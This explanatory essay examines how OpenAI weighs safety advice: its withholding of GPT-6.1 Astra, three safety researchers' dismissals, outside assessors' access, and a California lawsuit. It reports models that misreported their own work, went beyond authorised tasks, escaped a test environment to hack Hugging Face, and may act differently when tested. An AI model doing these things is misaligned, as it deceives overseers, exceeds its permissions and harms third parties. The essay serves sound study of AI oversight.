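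A partial release also lets a decision maker check her advisers' predictions about misuse before she decides whether to widen access. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI had opened its GPT-6 Cyber model to customers of its Daybreak Red programme by mid-November, after the model had found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

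On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex work with less human help, and had been expected to build it into ChatGPT and Codex.

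Explaining the decision in public, Jain said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" and that the model had not quite met the bar for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done.

In August, The Next Web asked whether anyone at OpenAI would still have the standing to speak up when a model reached a critical threshold, and whether the company would announce its next pause or leave others to discover it. GPT-6.1 Astra was a somewhat different case, because the reported faults concerned its conduct and not a capability threshold, but the head of safety systems did speak. The answer to the second question is less clear. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it earlier that day.

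OpenAI has not said why it released the earlier model in part but held this one back, though the nature of the faults may explain it. A company can block advanced cyber requests and leave the rest of a model working. A model that exceeds its authority or misreports its work might do so in any task, so there is no obvious part to switch off. The company therefore faces something close to a yes-or-no choice, in which the advisers' test results count for much more than their opinions. Tests can reveal both of the faults that Jain named.

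The word "trade-off" suggests that somebody weighed the model's benefits against its faults. Nobody has said publicly who argued for releasing it, how hard they argued, or whether the chief executive needed persuading. Perhaps nobody argued for it. Customers who pay for an agent to do long tasks unsupervised would be angry if it misdescribed its work, so product staff may also have wanted to hold the model back. If so, the decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch just before its developer conference when both sides see the same problem, but it is little evidence of what happens when they disagree.

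Selection is also a problem, because a company has good reason to publicise its head of safety's objections when it holds a model back, and much less reason when it releases the model anyway. Suppose a head of safety objects to four releases out of ten and the chief executive sides with him on two. If the company explains only the releases it cancels, outsiders will hear of two objections, both successful, and may conclude that he always gets his way.

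### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called the stated reasons pretexts and believed the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this.

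Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, one of two outside organisations that examined OpenAI's internal records after the attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

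Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email inbox. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting, that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. They also asked it to let safety staff talk openly with outside experts and to set out clearly how employees may do so. They denied leaking information to the press and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

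OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also said that the company would keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith, and that it agreed about monitoring and outside assessors. They gave no further details because they generally keep employment matters private.

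An outsider cannot settle this dispute. Employers commonly say little for privacy reasons, but an employer with a weak case could also cite privacy to avoid giving details. The three researchers have good reason to describe their own conduct favourably.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right, because they can't see the evidence either. Suppose a safety researcher used to think that there was a 1 percent chance of losing her job if she took a concern to an outside organisation. After the dismissals she thinks that OpenAI's account is probably true, with a likelihood of 80 percent, and that in this case her risk is still 1 percent. But if the company does punish critics, she puts her risk at 20 percent. Her overall estimate is now

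0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.

The risk she perceives has grown almost fivefold, although she mostly believes her employer.

People with moderate concerns are the most likely to fall silent. Someone who would accept a 10 percent risk to report what he considers a catastrophe will still report it, while someone who would accept only a 3 percent risk to report a doubtful test result will not. The chief executive may therefore hear from her most alarmed staff and miss the doubts of the others, whose advice would have been easier to use. She should also be slower to conclude from silence that nobody is worried.

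Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies on contact with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation. Even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, unclear rules add to the problem, because employees who cannot tell what is allowed will probably avoid some permitted contact too.

OpenAI does need to enforce confidentiality. Executives would tell safety staff less if they expected them to pass on whatever they learned, and safety staff who know less give worse advice. Employees also see more of the company's daily life than outsiders do. If researchers there openly criticise its decisions every day and keep their jobs, as OpenAI's statement claims, their colleagues will take that into account too. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees put their names to a contentious view by signing a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing alongside hundreds of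 others is much safer than being the only person in a meeting to object to a launch.

An Anthropic researcher resigned with dire warnings about where AI was heading. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision. A warning is more credible when the person giving it resigns over it, since someone only mildly concerned would be unlikely to give up his job. But an employee can do this only once, and the company is left with one fewer person willing to argue for caution internally.

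### Outside assessors as a third voice

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, two months after Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. ITPro notes that OpenAI also linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

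OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent pre-release testing of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined, among other things, whether the model would deceive people or undermine oversight, and how well it could carry out cyberattacks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. Testing the model alone also misses the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

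The agreements differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Assessor | What its staff will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
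| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

A third adviser who only adds another opinion usually contributes little. Outside assessors are more useful because they find evidence and because the chief executive does not decide their promotions.

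Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, and that the company's safety team would have a 60 percent chance of finding it if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the tendency exists falls to about 15 percent. If an outside team, using its own methods and with a 50 percent chance of finding the tendency if it exists, also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent. But if the outside team sees only material that the safety team has already searched, and can find only what the safety team would have found, the chance stays at about 15 percent. The second report then adds no information, though it may well make the chief executive more confident.

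The assessors' access therefore matters more than their number. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and to many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which lets readers interpret gaps in the report.

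Transluce can also bypass the chief executive and take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings even where the public sees a redacted version. OpenAI's written rules don't guarantee that the committee will hear about a dispute between the chief executive and his own Safety Advisory Group, so on alignment tests the board may hear more reliably from Transluce than from the internal group.

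These assessors are not entirely neutral. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but it hopes for a larger assessment in 2027, which OpenAI could call off. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, but its reputation depends on finding faults the company missed. It's hard to say which incentive will be stronger, and it probably differs among the four. thezvi thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

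### Does the access match the promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

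Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm the claim for its own staff. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable things to check.

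OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Some of the restrictions do more harm than others. Redacting a trade secret from a published report withholds some information from the public, but the board's committee can still read Transluce's full version. The approved list could keep information from everyone. An engineer with a doubt about a test has to tell the company he wants to talk, a few weeks after it dismissed two people who say it objected to their contacts with outside organisations. He may decide the doubt is not important enough to raise.

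More access would not guarantee a thorough assessment. Mother Jones reports that when METR's staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Six weeks or four months should allow more careful work, unless the assessors also get proportionally more to read.

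thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. A release decided before mid-January would in any case come too early for Transluce's complete findings. The follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 may come closer, because it is meant to include information on how test results inform release decisions. An assessor with that information could compare what the tests found with what OpenAI released. Even then he would not necessarily learn what anyone had argued.

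### What a court might bring out

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on the day it announced the assessors, alleging that the company developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

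This claim about whose advice prevails inside the company comes from one party to a lawsuit, and no court has tested it. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. An escape from a test environment is also better evidence of how well the company contained its models than of how its leaders listened to their advisers.

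The case could produce better evidence than anything now public. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint says that OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court orders the company to hand over more, the documents might include warnings that staff wrote before the attack and the replies they received. They would mostly be about testing, though some might be about releases. A settlement could keep all of them private.
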